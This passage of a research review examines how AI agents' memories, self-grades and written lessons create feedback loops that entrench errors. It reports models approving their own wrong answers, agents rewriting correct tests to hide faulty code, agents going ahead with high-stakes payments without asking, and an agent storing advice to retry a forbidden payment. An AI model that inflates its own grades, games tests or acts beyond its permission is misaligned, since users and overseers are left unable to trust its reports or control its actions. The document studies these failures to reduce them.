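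Rare cases can be lost because a finite sample can miss them. If one example in 1,000 is unusual, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. A model trained only on that sample may never produce the unusual case, and then the next model, trained only on its output, can't learn it.

The early experiments often replaced all the old data in each round. Later work found that adding the synthetic data to the real data could prevent collapse. As a simplified example, suppose 10% of real examples have some feature, each round produces 1,000 new examples, and the model's only errors come from random sampling. The feature's share in the first sample will typically be off by about 1 percentage point. If each new sample replaces the last, the typical error grows to about 9 points after 100 rounds. If all samples stay in the training data, it grows to only about 1.2 points, because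 each new sample is a smaller part of the total.

Keeping old data is less effective against a skew that always pushes the same way. If every model exaggerates the feature by 1 point, its share in the accumulated data is about 4 points too high after 100 rounds and keeps rising slowly. If new data replaced the old data each round, the skew would grow by 1 point per round.

This helps explain why recent papers disagree about whether accumulating real data prevents collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable with purely synthetic data, but that accumulating real data can reduce it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites other researchers who argue that accumulation only delays collapse, or that collapse can persist even when real and synthetic data are mixed. *Screening Collapse* notes that accumulation prevents collapse only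 under certain conditions. It is therefore too strong to say that keeping real data prevents collapse, although keeping it is clearly better than discarding it.

Fresh real data provides stronger protection. If it makes up 10% of the training data in every round, only 90% of the existing skew carries over to the next round, which is a loop gain of 0.9. A model that adds 1 point of skew per round would then settle at 9 points in the training data, which is still a large error. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that 10% fresh data was too little in one experiment with diffusion models, which are often used to generate images. As errors accumulated, the models' output kept drifting away from the real data.

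Changes to training can help too. The training method in *ForTIFAI* (2025) ignored words that the model already predicted with high confidence, since these were more likely to be machine-generated. Models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before beginning to collapse.

Chen and colleagues warn against applying their results on memory directly to retraining. Training averages over a large body of data, while an agent may read only a few records before deciding, so chance affects the agent much more. Retraining also usually has real data available in every round. A purchasing agent's memory has comparable data only if someone adds outside evidence, such as the warehouse's delivery times.

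## Agents that grade their own past work

The purchasing agent grades each order days before the warehouse's delivery times could show whether it went well. Other tasks never produce a clear result. For example, nobody might check whether an agent's market summary was accurate. Having a person review every episode would cancel much of the benefit of using an agent. A language model can grade any task with one more call, so many agents grade themselves or use a similar model as the judge.

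An agent may use these grades to decide which episodes to store, which to retrieve and how far to trust what it retrieves. Work with a good grade gets reused whether or not it was correct, so Asadolahi and colleagues treat the stored grade as a reward. They studied self-grade inflation, in which an agent gives its work higher grades than the work deserves.

### How often models approve their own mistakes

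In one study, three models answered factual questions and graded their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The method for checking the answers differed somewhat between models, so this isn't a reliable ranking. When the questions are hard, most of the approved answers can be wrong. In one set of 300 answers, Haiku approved 144, of which only 15 were right.

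Models also overrate single actions. In *S3Gym* (2026), seven models played seven text-based games and scored each of their own moves, 116,117 in total, while a hidden program recorded the real scores. In five of the seven games, the models credited worthless moves more often than they overlooked valuable ones. They were right about whether a move earned points 88% of the time in Snake, but only 50% of the time in a chess-like game that required them to track many pieces at once.

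### Ranking and trust

Inflated grades give wrong episodes more influence in two ways. The first is through ranking, in systems that retrieve highly graded episodes more often. Asadolahi and colleagues model this by making an episode's chance of retrieval proportional to *e*^(*Q*/*T*), where *Q* is the grade, from 0 to 1, and a smaller *T* increases the advantage of high grades.

Suppose a store holds 80 right episodes and 20 wrong ones, and *T* is 0.5. With accurate grades, each right episode has a weight of *e*², or about 7.4, and each wrong one has a weight of 1. Wrong episodes then make up 20/(20 + 591), or 3.3%, of what the agent retrieves. If the agent gives every episode full marks, all the weights are equal and wrong episodes make up 20%, about six times the share with accurate grades.

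The second channel is trust, meaning how much the agent relies on an episode it has retrieved. Many agents retrieve episodes by similarity alone, but the grade still appears in the prompt next to the episode. A model is likely to treat an old order marked "success" as an example to follow and the same order marked "failure" as a warning. If a "success" mark makes the agent three times as likely to follow an episode, a wrongly awarded one triples that episode's influence. In a system with both channels, the two factors multiply.

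### How the wrong share settles

To measure the loop, Asadolahi and colleagues ran an agent on BIRD, a benchmark with 1,534 questions about databases. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past episodes with their grades, made a plan and wrote a query in SQL, a database language. The model that wrote the query then graded it without seeing the right answer, and the agent stored the episode. Retrieval ignored the grades, so they could affect the agent only by changing how much it trusted the episodes it retrieved.

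The researchers later compared the queries with the correct ones. The agent's error rate was 32% when it had retrieved no wrong memories that it trusted, and 61% when all four were wrong and trusted. A straight line fitted to all the data gives:

*e* = 0.32 + 0.38*p*

From here on, *e* is the agent's error rate, and *p* is the share of its trusted memories that are wrong. The agent approved 76% of its incorrect queries and 90% of its correct ones.

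Suppose the agent starts with a clean memory and answers 1,000 questions. It gets 320 wrong and 680 right, then approves 243 of the wrong queries and 612 of the right ones. So 243 of the 855 newly trusted memories, or 28%, are wrong. This is the result of generous grading alone, before any feedback. For any error rate, the wrong share of newly trusted memories is:

*q* = 0.76*e* / (0.76*e* + 0.90(1 − *e*))

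With feedback, the agent then works from a memory that is 28% wrong, which raises its error rate and lets in more wrong memories:

| Wrong share of trusted memories | Error rate | Wrong share of newly trusted memories |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.0% | 28.4% |
| 28.4% | 42.8% | 38.7% |
| 38.7% | 46.7% | 42.5% |
| 42.5% | 48.2% | 44.0% |
| 44.8% | 49.0% | 44.8% |

The share settles at 44.8%. The real agent never deleted anything, so its memory would approach this level more slowly than the table suggests.

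The loop gain near the settled level is the change in *q* for a small change in *p*:

gain = 0.38 × 0.76 × 0.90 / (0.90 − 0.14*e*)²

With *e* = 0.49, this is about 0.38. The gain is almost the same as the slope of the line because the agent approved right and wrong queries at similar rates. Feedback should multiply the original 28% by 1/(1 − 0.38), or about 1.6, according to the general formula for a loop that settles, which gives 45%. In the experiment, 42% of the trusted memories were wrong.

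This close match is weaker evidence than it looks. The 28% describes an agent that reads only clean memories, not an agent without a memory. The agent without a memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong, and if the same grader had judged its work, about 43% of the approved queries would have been wrong. One would therefore expect a figure near 42% even if the memory had no effect.

The slope may also overstate the influence of wrong memories. A confusing database may lead the agent to get both an old and a new question about it wrong without one error causing the other. Asadolahi and colleagues partly checked for this by grouping questions by difficulty, and found slopes of 0.32 to 0.40 within the groups. But when they recalculated the slope using the eight most similar episodes instead of four, it rose to 0.44. The agent had never read the additional four, so they can't have influenced it.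 This suggests that part of the relationship has another cause and that the true gain is below 0.38.

### What a complete takeover would require

Wrong memories can fill the trusted store permanently only if the agent then gets every new task wrong. Otherwise it will produce some right work and approve most of it. If every trusted memory were wrong, the fitted line gives an error rate of 0.32 + 0.38, or 70%. Out of 1,000 new queries, the agent would approve 532 wrong answers and 270 right ones, so only 66% of the new memories would be wrong. That share would then keep falling toward 45%. For wrong memories to fill the store permanently, the slope would have to be at least 0.68, nearly twice the measured 0.38.

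By contrast, the agents that Chen and colleagues studied answered the same question repeatedly and could copy a false record every time, so their error rate could reach 100%. The database agent faced a new question each time and could still work out some answers itself.

### Why lowering all the grades doesn't help

If an agent grades too generously, marking everything down can't separate good decisions from bad ones that received the same grade. If two orders both have a grade of 1 and only one went well, any formula that uses only the grade will give both the same new grade. If the formula also preserves the ranking of the grades, a system that ranks by grade will retrieve the same episodes as before.

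Asadolahi and colleagues confirmed this on 50 factual memories. Several standard ways to rescale the grades left the ranking unchanged. Even two methods fitted to the right answers, which a working agent wouldn't have, raised the correlation between grades and truth from −0.08 to only 0.08 and 0.10, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. Marking everything down could make an agent rely less on its memory, but it would lose the good episodes along with the bad.

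### A second opinion with the same mistakes

Telling the two orders apart requires information about each one. The researchers tried to get it by having other models regrade the 300 Haiku answers and by checking the answers against retrieved documents. In each case, they lowered the grades of answers that the check contradicted. Before these adjustments, the grades had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth.

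| Check | Correlation of its verdicts with the truth | Correlation of its errors with Haiku's grading errors | Correlation of grades with the truth afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of all three | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Retrieved documents | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

The larger judges were somewhat better at recognizing the truth, but they tended to make the same mistakes as Haiku. When all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. The document check lowered the grades of 123 approved answers, all of them wrong. Of the 21 answers still approved, 15 were right, so the share of approved answers that were right rose from 10% to 71%.

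A little algebra shows why shared errors matter so much. Let *b* be the inflation in an episode's grade, and suppose the judge repeats a fraction *β* of it and adds an unrelated error *η*. If the agent moves its grade a fraction *α* of the way toward the judge's, the remaining inflation is:

(1 − *α*(1 − *β*))*b* + *αη*

Moving halfway toward a judge with independent errors (*β* = 0) removes half of the inflation. If the judge repeats 80% of the inflation, the same step removes 10% of it. If the judge repeats all of it, the step removes none and adds the judge's own error.

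Shared errors only partly explain why the judges did so badly. Even GPT-5.4's verdicts correlated only weakly with the truth, so it probably lacked many of the answers too. A document can supply a fact that neither model has learned.

Other research also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer. Choosing a more accurate judge may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models from the same developer.

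*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information as a panel whose errors are correlated. For *k* judges with an average error correlation of *r*, the number is about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges would never raise the number to 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole test.

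A different type of program doesn't necessarily make independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized judging models from two vendors and found that their errors overlapped.

### Do models favor their own work?

A judge might also recognize and prefer its own style, which researchers call self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. Eight of the models were significantly more likely to say that failing code would pass if they had written it. GPT-5 judged 97% of the test results correctly, but it was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code from unrelated models. On a separate test of following instructions, using a panel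 of five models as judges reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models judging medical answers also favored their own answers, with or without a list of grading criteria. But *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no self-preference in the one model that judged its own summaries, though the test could have missed a small effect. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) also reports no detectable preference for a model's own writing, only a shared preference for model-written text.

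A model may also approve its own mistake because it can't solve the problem. To separate this from favoritism, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong answer from another model. In one reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35% chance of being better than the alternative, only about 6 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. When the researchers reproduced four earlier studies, about half of the self-preference results lost statistical significance after this correction.

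A wrong episode enters the memory store whether the agent approved it out of favoritism or because it couldn't solve the problem, but the two causes need different remedies. A company can reduce favoritism by using another developer's model as the judge, but if that model can't solve the problem either, it may approve the same mistakes.

### Checking the database agent's work

Asadolahi and colleagues then tested whether outside evidence could improve the database agent. A program looked for three signs that a stored query was wrong:

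- it crashed, took too long or gave different results when run twice
- it returned nothing for a question that should have an answer
- it searched for a name or other text that wasn't in the question, which suggests that the agent had copied it from an old episode

When the program found one of these signs, it changed the episode's grade from success to failure and left everything else unchanged. It did not need the correct answers or any extra calls to a model.

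This check missed many of the wrong queries, but 90% of the queries it flagged were wrong, compared with about 46% of all queries. The accuracy of the flags matters more than how many errors they catch. If marking down a wrong episode helps as much as marking down a right one hurts, the check is useful as long as more than half its flags are correct.

The researchers ran the agents with the questions in two different orders. The table shows the share of queries that gave the correct result:

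| Agent | First order | Second order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-graded memory with corrections | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

Even with 42% of its trusted episodes wrong, the memory gave the agent about 25 more right answers out of 1,534 than having no memory. Correcting the grades added about 44 more. The agents with and without corrections differed only in their stored grades, so this is more direct evidence than the fitted line that trusting wrong episodes does harm. But the corrections helped twice as much in one order as in the other, and two orders are too few to tell how much they usually help.

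The purchasing agent could use a similar check that marks down any order with no warehouse receipt by the requested date. This would catch late deliveries wrongly marked as successes. But it wouldn't remove the preference for Alder, and neither would deleting episodes with poor results.

### When self-grading works well enough

Ouyang and colleagues found that ReasoningBank's self-graded lessons also helped models other than Gemini 2.5 Flash, raising success on web-browsing tasks by 7.2 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When they checked the judge's verdicts on the shopping tasks, only 72.7% were correct. The agent's success rate hardly changed when they simulated judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time, although perfect grades worked best.

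The loop equations help explain this. The simulated judges made mistakes at random, so one with 80% accuracy approves 80% of right work and 20% of wrong work. With that judge and the database agent's other numbers, the equations predict that the wrong share of trusted memories would settle at about 13%. With the agent's own grades, they predict a share near 45%, because those grades were right only about 60% of the time and most of the errors were approvals of wrong queries. The simulation is also a fairly mild test, because random mistakes are easier to tolerate than mistakes the judge shares with the agent.

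A judge can also provide more than a pass or fail. *Hippo* (2026) replaced its agent's judge with official success labels, and success fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points on five websites. The official labels were more reliable, but the judge had also explained failures and separated real successes from lucky ones. The experiment removed this information along with the judge's verdicts, so it doesn't show that a model's verdicts are better than the official labels.

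Recent models can learn a lot without official results if they can see the effects of their actions. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot through camera images and rewrote its notes after each attempt. Over eight tasks with 20 attempts each, it succeeded 73.8% of the time when it learned the official result after each attempt, and 65.0% when it didn't. On the four tasks in which the objects' layout varied, its average score over the last five attempts was 98.0 with official results and 90.0 without, compared with 71.2 for an agent that had only a description of the task and no notes from earlier attempts. On the four tasks that required the most precision, official results made no difference to the average success rate. The camera images gave the model outside evidence, which the purchasing agent lacks when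 it grades an order.

Self-grading is most useful when agents have no better way to check their work. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), agents that designed their own tests did well on customer service tasks, where running a program can't show whether the agent followed company policy. On tasks where every agent could check its work by running code, they did worse than the other agents that learned from experience.

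Accurate grades don't guarantee that an agent will improve. *S3Gym* compared how accurately models graded their moves in each stretch of play with how much their results improved afterward, and found almost no correlation (−0.01). An agent can correctly grade a move as a failure and still misidentify the cause.

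## Lessons written from luck and error

Suppose a snowstorm delays one of Birch's deliveries by two days. The purchasing agent correctly marks the order as a failure, but it then blames the supplier instead of the weather and writes a lesson to use Alder for urgent orders.

### From one event to a general rule

If the agent stored the late delivery as an episode, it would be one record among hundreds, and the agent might retrieve it along with several orders that Birch delivered on time. A lesson drawn from that delivery can determine how the agent handles every urgent order from then on. Some agents load their lessons with every task, so the lesson affects even orders that look nothing like the old one.

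The agent also has to guess what went wrong. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, point out that an episode can contain many actions but has only one label, success or failure. The label doesn't show which action mattered or under which conditions.

An agent can easily leave those conditions out of the lesson. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) show why this matters with a simple model in which an action is right in one situation and harmful in all others. An agent that follows a note exactly does no harm if the note records both the action and the situation, but if it records only the action, the agent does harm whenever the situation differs. If one in ten later tasks matches the original situation, leaving the situation out of the note raises the rate of harmful actions from 0% to 90%, even though the advice is still correct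 in the original situation.

If a good supplier delivers 5% of its orders late, there is a 64% chance that at least one of its first 20 orders will be late. An agent that writes a lesson after every failure will probably soon write one against a good supplier because of bad luck.

### Blaming the better tool for bad luck

People often judge a decision by its outcome instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether language models write this bias into their lessons and then act on those lessons.

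The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that did the same job at the same cost. A log covering 180 to 365 past runs of each tool showed success rates of 80% to 93% for the better tool and 50% to 70% for the worse one. Each test had three steps:

1. A script described a previous run in which an agent had used one of the tools, and assigned the run either a success or a temporary failure.
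2. A model wrote a lesson from that run, using a lightly edited version of ReasoningBank's instructions.
3. A new session of the same model read the log, the previous result and the lesson, then named the tool it would call first in the next run.

One failure hardly changes the evidence. In one sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs, or 84.2%. Another failure would lower this to 83.8%, still well above the other tool's rate of about 60%. The models could see these numbers when they chose.

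A lesson written from an unlucky failure of the better tool led models to choose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. The rate was 0.4% with an irrelevant note in place of the lesson, and also 0.4% with a lesson written from a success of the better tool.

The lesson had this effect only when the latest run had failed. When the models read the same lesson after a success, they chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. As a rough estimate, if the better tool fails in 15% of runs, an agent with this lesson would make between one and two extra wrong choices per 100 runs.

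Not all of these choices were clear mistakes. In half the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and the lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points. In the other half, the log had no such statement, and the effect was about 18 points. A recent failure in those tasks could mean that the tool was still broken, so switching might be reasonable. The 4-point effect is therefore the better measure of plain error.

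Good luck had almost no effect. After a lucky success of the worse tool, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. One possible reason is that ReasoningBank has separate instructions for failures, under which the model must explain why the attempt failed and how to prevent a repeat, even if there was nothing to fix. Nakayashiki didn't test this explanation, and the scripts also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one.

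If this pattern holds more widely, Birch could lose orders through bad luck that it wouldn't win back through good luck. Selective feedback would then keep the lesson from being corrected.

### Different models and different instructions

Nakayashiki also tried two other sets of writing instructions. One added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand. The other used the same wording after successes and failures, and let the model say that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after an unlucky failure of the better one:

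| Model | Lesson, original instructions | Lesson, judging the decision | Lesson, same wording for both outcomes | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
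| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all eleven | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The lessons help explain the differences. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was "expected variance" and advised keeping the better tool. Grok 4.7 wrote that the historical success rate was "a weak tie-break, not a health check", which is bad advice when the log covers hundreds of runs. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a more sensible lesson, which recommended switching to the other tool if the first one failed during a run. But the new session overlooked that condition and applied the advice to its first choice in the next run.

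Both changes helped on average, but neither worked for every model, and they could have a drawback. Every failure in the experiment was due purely to chance, but a model allowed to say that nothing needs to change might also ignore a failure that shows a tool has broken.

The experiment tests one link of the feedback loop. Each model read one lesson once and named a tool without running it, so the results don't show what the next lesson would have been. An agent that switched to the worse tool would soon see it fail more often, which might correct the mistake. An agent choosing between two equally good suppliers would get no such correction.

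### Notes that apply too widely

A lesson can cause trouble even if nothing went wrong in the episode that produced it. Liang and colleagues had five Claude models do small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user told it to go ahead without asking, and the model wrote a note for future sessions. Another model compared 599 of these notes with the original instructions and rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instructions. Many turned permission for one chore into a standing rule.

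The researchers then gave the models simulated tasks with much higher stakes, in which the safe choice was to ask the user before acting. In one, going ahead would send about $1.2 million in payments to an unverified account. To separate the effect of the rule from that of the episode, some models received their own note and others the full transcript of the chore. On the everyday tasks, such as cancelling a care visit, they acted without asking at these rates:

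| Model | No memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

For three of the models, the note did far more harm than the transcript. For Opus 4.8 the two did about equal harm, so storing full episodes isn't a complete remedy. Checking how broad a note sounds isn't one either, because notes that the judging model rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest ones.

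Notes about how to treat the user also had side effects. After users asked for kindness during a hard time, Sonnet 4.6 missed errors in 29% of their incorrect math solutions, up from 22%. After users complained that feedback was too gentle, Opus 4.7 found nonexistent flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

The difference between rules and episodes was largest in a coding experiment. The models first spent ten sessions repairing outdated software tests, where the code was correct and changing the test was the right fix. They then faced 50 cases in which the test was right and the code was faulty. In one, a permission check gave administrator rights to unknown users. Sonnet 5 hid the fault by changing the test in 3% of attempts without memory, 1% with transcripts of the ten sessions, and 82% with its own notes. A note from a single session raised the rate to 54%. Fable 5 was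 again the least affected, at about 5% with notes.

This type of mistake could strengthen a feedback loop, because a software test is evidence from outside the agent's own record of decisions. If the agent rewrites the test to accept faulty code, the test passes, and the agent has another apparent success to learn from.

These rates don't show how often such failures happen in normal use, because Liang and colleagues chose later tasks in which the note's advice was wrong and loaded the note every time. Most of the models they tested came from one company, although OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a similar problem. Its notes were narrower than the Claude models' notes but still raised its rate of hiding faults from 36% to 96%.

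### How a deleted rule can come back

Even if someone deletes the rule about urgent orders, the agent can infer it again from the orders it placed while following it. If those orders all arrived on time, the rule will seem better supported than before. The old rule may also have led to others, such as a preference for Alder in every category of office supplies, which remain in the memory store after the original is deleted. Restoring an earlier version of the store would remove all of this, along with anything useful the agent had learned since.

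Wang and colleagues break the process into three probabilities. When the agent writes a new rule:

chance of storing a faulty rule with a faulty ancestor = *q* × *α* × *η*

Here *q* is the chance that the agent is working from at least one episode in which it was shown a faulty rule, *α* is the chance that the new rule is then faulty too, and *η* is the chance that the agent stores it. If these are 50%, 40% and 90%, their product is 18%. A company can lower any of the three, for example by excluding affected episodes when the agent writes rules, or by checking new rules before storage. The product is not a loop gain, because it doesn't measure how many new faulty rules each old one leads to.

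The evidence that this happens in practice is suggestive but weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if the agent did at least 5 percentage points worse on tasks where it had retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 points. But task difficulty could also explain this, since related rules that an agent retrieves mainly on hard tasks will all look harmful. The analysis gives no group sizes, so readers can't tell how much of the gap is due to chance.

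Mistakes can recur after an agent has written lessons about them. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes a 500-task run in which the agent kept adding lessons and had 142 failures. Of these failures, 115 (81%) closely resembled at least one later failure. There was no comparison run without lessons, so the lessons may still have prevented other failures.

### Discarding rules after use

Wang and colleagues' agent discards its advice after each task and has four ways to use old episodes. It can read them as they are, extract useful actions from the successes, form a plan from the successes, or use the failures to list mistakes to avoid. It usually picks the method that has worked best on similar tasks, but sometimes tries others.

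The researchers tested it with three models on household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments, all simulated. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted new ones. The table shows the average over all nine combinations:

| What the agent keeps | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Episodes, with advice discarded after use | 59.9% |
| Episodes only | 53.5% |
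| Rules only | 49.0% |
| Episodes and rules | 49.3% |

Adding stored rules to the episodes made the average worse. The agent that discarded its advice had the best result in seven of the nine combinations. Both exceptions were with the model Gemma 4, where Reflexion's written lessons did slightly better on household tasks (98.0% against 97.3%) and keeping both episodes and rules did slightly better on science experiments (56.3% against 54.1%). Both gaps are small compared with the variation between runs.

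Another test isolated the effect of discarding advice. Both versions of the agent wrote advice for the current task, but one stored it for later tasks and the other discarded it. With Llama-4-Scout, discarding the advice raised success by 28.0 points on household tasks and 12.3 points on shopping. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, which was much better at the household tasks to begin with, the gains were only 3.3 and 6.7 points.

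An agent that discards everything has to work out good rules again each time. One compromise is to keep only the rules that pass a check. On the shopping tasks, the success rate of an agent that stored rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 had to approve them first. But when the researchers gave approved rules to the agent that normally discards its advice, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. This was a small test with one model, but it suggests that even approved rules can hurt performance.

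### Keeping a lesson with its episode

Lee and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, instead stores each lesson with links to an analysis of the episode behind it and to the full record. The agent reads all the lessons at the start of a task. It is instructed to open the full record if a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed attempt. The purchasing agent could then find out about the snowstorm, if the record mentioned it.

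On eight sets of tasks, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored an average of 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links. The researchers also measured how often the agent failed tasks that it usually solved without memory. It failed 6.5% of the time with the lessons alone, 4.5% with the links and 9.7% when it repeated the tasks without memory. An agent can therefore fail a task it has solved before even without a bad lesson.

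Another model examined 355 failures from five memory systems, all on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. It traced 52% of the failures to something in memory. In 20% of all the failures the stored item was wrong, and in 12% it was valid but didn't apply to the task.

Stored lessons helped in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, while stored rules did worse than plain episodes in the one by Wang and colleagues. A feedback loop could explain the difference. Lee and colleagues took their lessons from attempts made without memory and never changed the store afterward, so a bad lesson could mislead the agent but couldn't affect the episodes used to write later lessons. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, agents learned for ten rounds from episodes that their own rules had influenced. This is only a plausible explanation, because the experiments also used different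 models, tasks and ways of writing lessons.

### Separate reviewers for lessons

Sometimes an agent writes a lesson that reinforces its own mistake. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) call this the self-confirmation trap in *Beyond Self-Reflection*. In their example, the rules forbid customers to pay for a changed reservation with a travel certificate. An agent tries it anyway, and the system rejects the payment. The agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order, and stores advice to reorder them and try the forbidden payment again.

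One remedy is to divide the work among three models. Two different models each attempt the task twice, and the third compares the four attempts and proposes lessons. The first two then review each lesson separately, and it enters the store only if both approve.

Three people checked the lessons that four methods had stored from retail customer service tasks, without knowing which method produced each one. When a model reflected on its own single attempt, 22% of the lessons justified a mistake. The share was 16% for ReasoningBank, 11% for ReasoningBank when it compared four attempts by the same model, and 5% for the method with separate reviewers.

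Out of every 1,000 proposed lessons, 800 were correct and 200 were wrong. Both reviewers approved 656 of the correct lessons and 24 of the wrong ones. Requiring both approvals reduced the wrong share from 20% to 3.5%, but also discarded 144 correct lessons.

Individually, the two reviewers rejected 60% and 68% of the wrong lessons, and at least one of them rejected 88%. If their mistakes were independent, that last figure would be 87%, so they shared few mistakes, unlike the panels of judges that graded agents' answers. One likely reason is that these reviewers could read the rules, the system's responses and all four attempts, so they depended less on what they already knew. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons they tested, so the close match could be partly luck.

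The effect on the agent's work was smaller. On retail tasks it had seen before, the agent succeeded 82.2% of the time without memory, 87.1% with lessons from a separate writer, and 88.6% when reviewers also checked those lessons. When a single model filled every role, the success rate was 86.6% to 87.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from comparing several attempts and writing lessons from them, rather than from reviewing the lessons.

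The reviewers also judged lessons by reading them, without trying them out. Their prompt used the same field for official rules and lessons from earlier tasks, so a mistaken lesson that got through once could look like policy the next time.

Finally, Zhu and colleagues tested what to do with a bad lesson that is already in the store. They selected new retail tasks for which the agent retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed as wrong, and ran 60 attempts under each of three conditions:

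| What happened to the lesson | Agent repeated the mistake | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

The other lessons stayed the same, so this is good evidence that a bad lesson can cause mistakes, at least in these selected cases. But the agent still made the same mistake 30% of the time without the lesson. An agent that keeps learning could relearn the bad lesson from one of those mistakes, which is a reason to correct a lesson instead of just deleting it.

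## How planning and tool use carry a skew forward

The skews described so far pass from one task to the next through the agent's records. A skew can also spread within a single task, because the earlier steps determine what the later ones have to work with.

### How one assumption shapes a whole task

Suppose the purchasing agent gets another request for forty boxes of paper by Friday and assumes that Alder is the usual supplier. It plans to check Alder's delivery date, confirm that the price is within budget and place the order. Alder can deliver on Thursday within budget, so the agent marks the task a success. It never checks Birch, which is selling the same paper for 20% less this week.

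Because of the assumption, the agent read only Alder's page, compared Alder's price with the budget instead of with Birch's price, and counted any affordable delivery by Friday as a success. No later step could contradict the assumption, because none could return a fact about Birch.

If an agent checks one supplier first more often than another, its orders will have almost the same skew. Suppose it checks Alder first 60% of the time and stops at the first acceptable offer. If 95% of offers are acceptable, Alder gets about 59% of the orders, even when Birch is cheaper. A large price difference corrects the skew only if the agent compares prices.

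*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes premature commitment, in which an agent settles on one interpretation early and the rest of its work looks coherent whether or not that interpretation was right. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), agents become less likely to question an assumption as they reuse it over many steps.

Considering more options may not prevent an agent's planning mistakes. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested agents that answered questions by following links through a network of facts. Every network contained a correct route, but accuracy fell quickly as the routes got longer, mainly because agents chose links that looked good at the time. Keeping more routes open only delayed this mistake.

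Committing early to a plan doesn't always make the final result worse. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared long plans based on assumptions about what the agent hadn't observed with cautious plans based only on what it had. Both were about equally accurate with all three models tested. The cautious plans led to fewer failed attempts but needed more calls to the model.

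### Searching from a bad start

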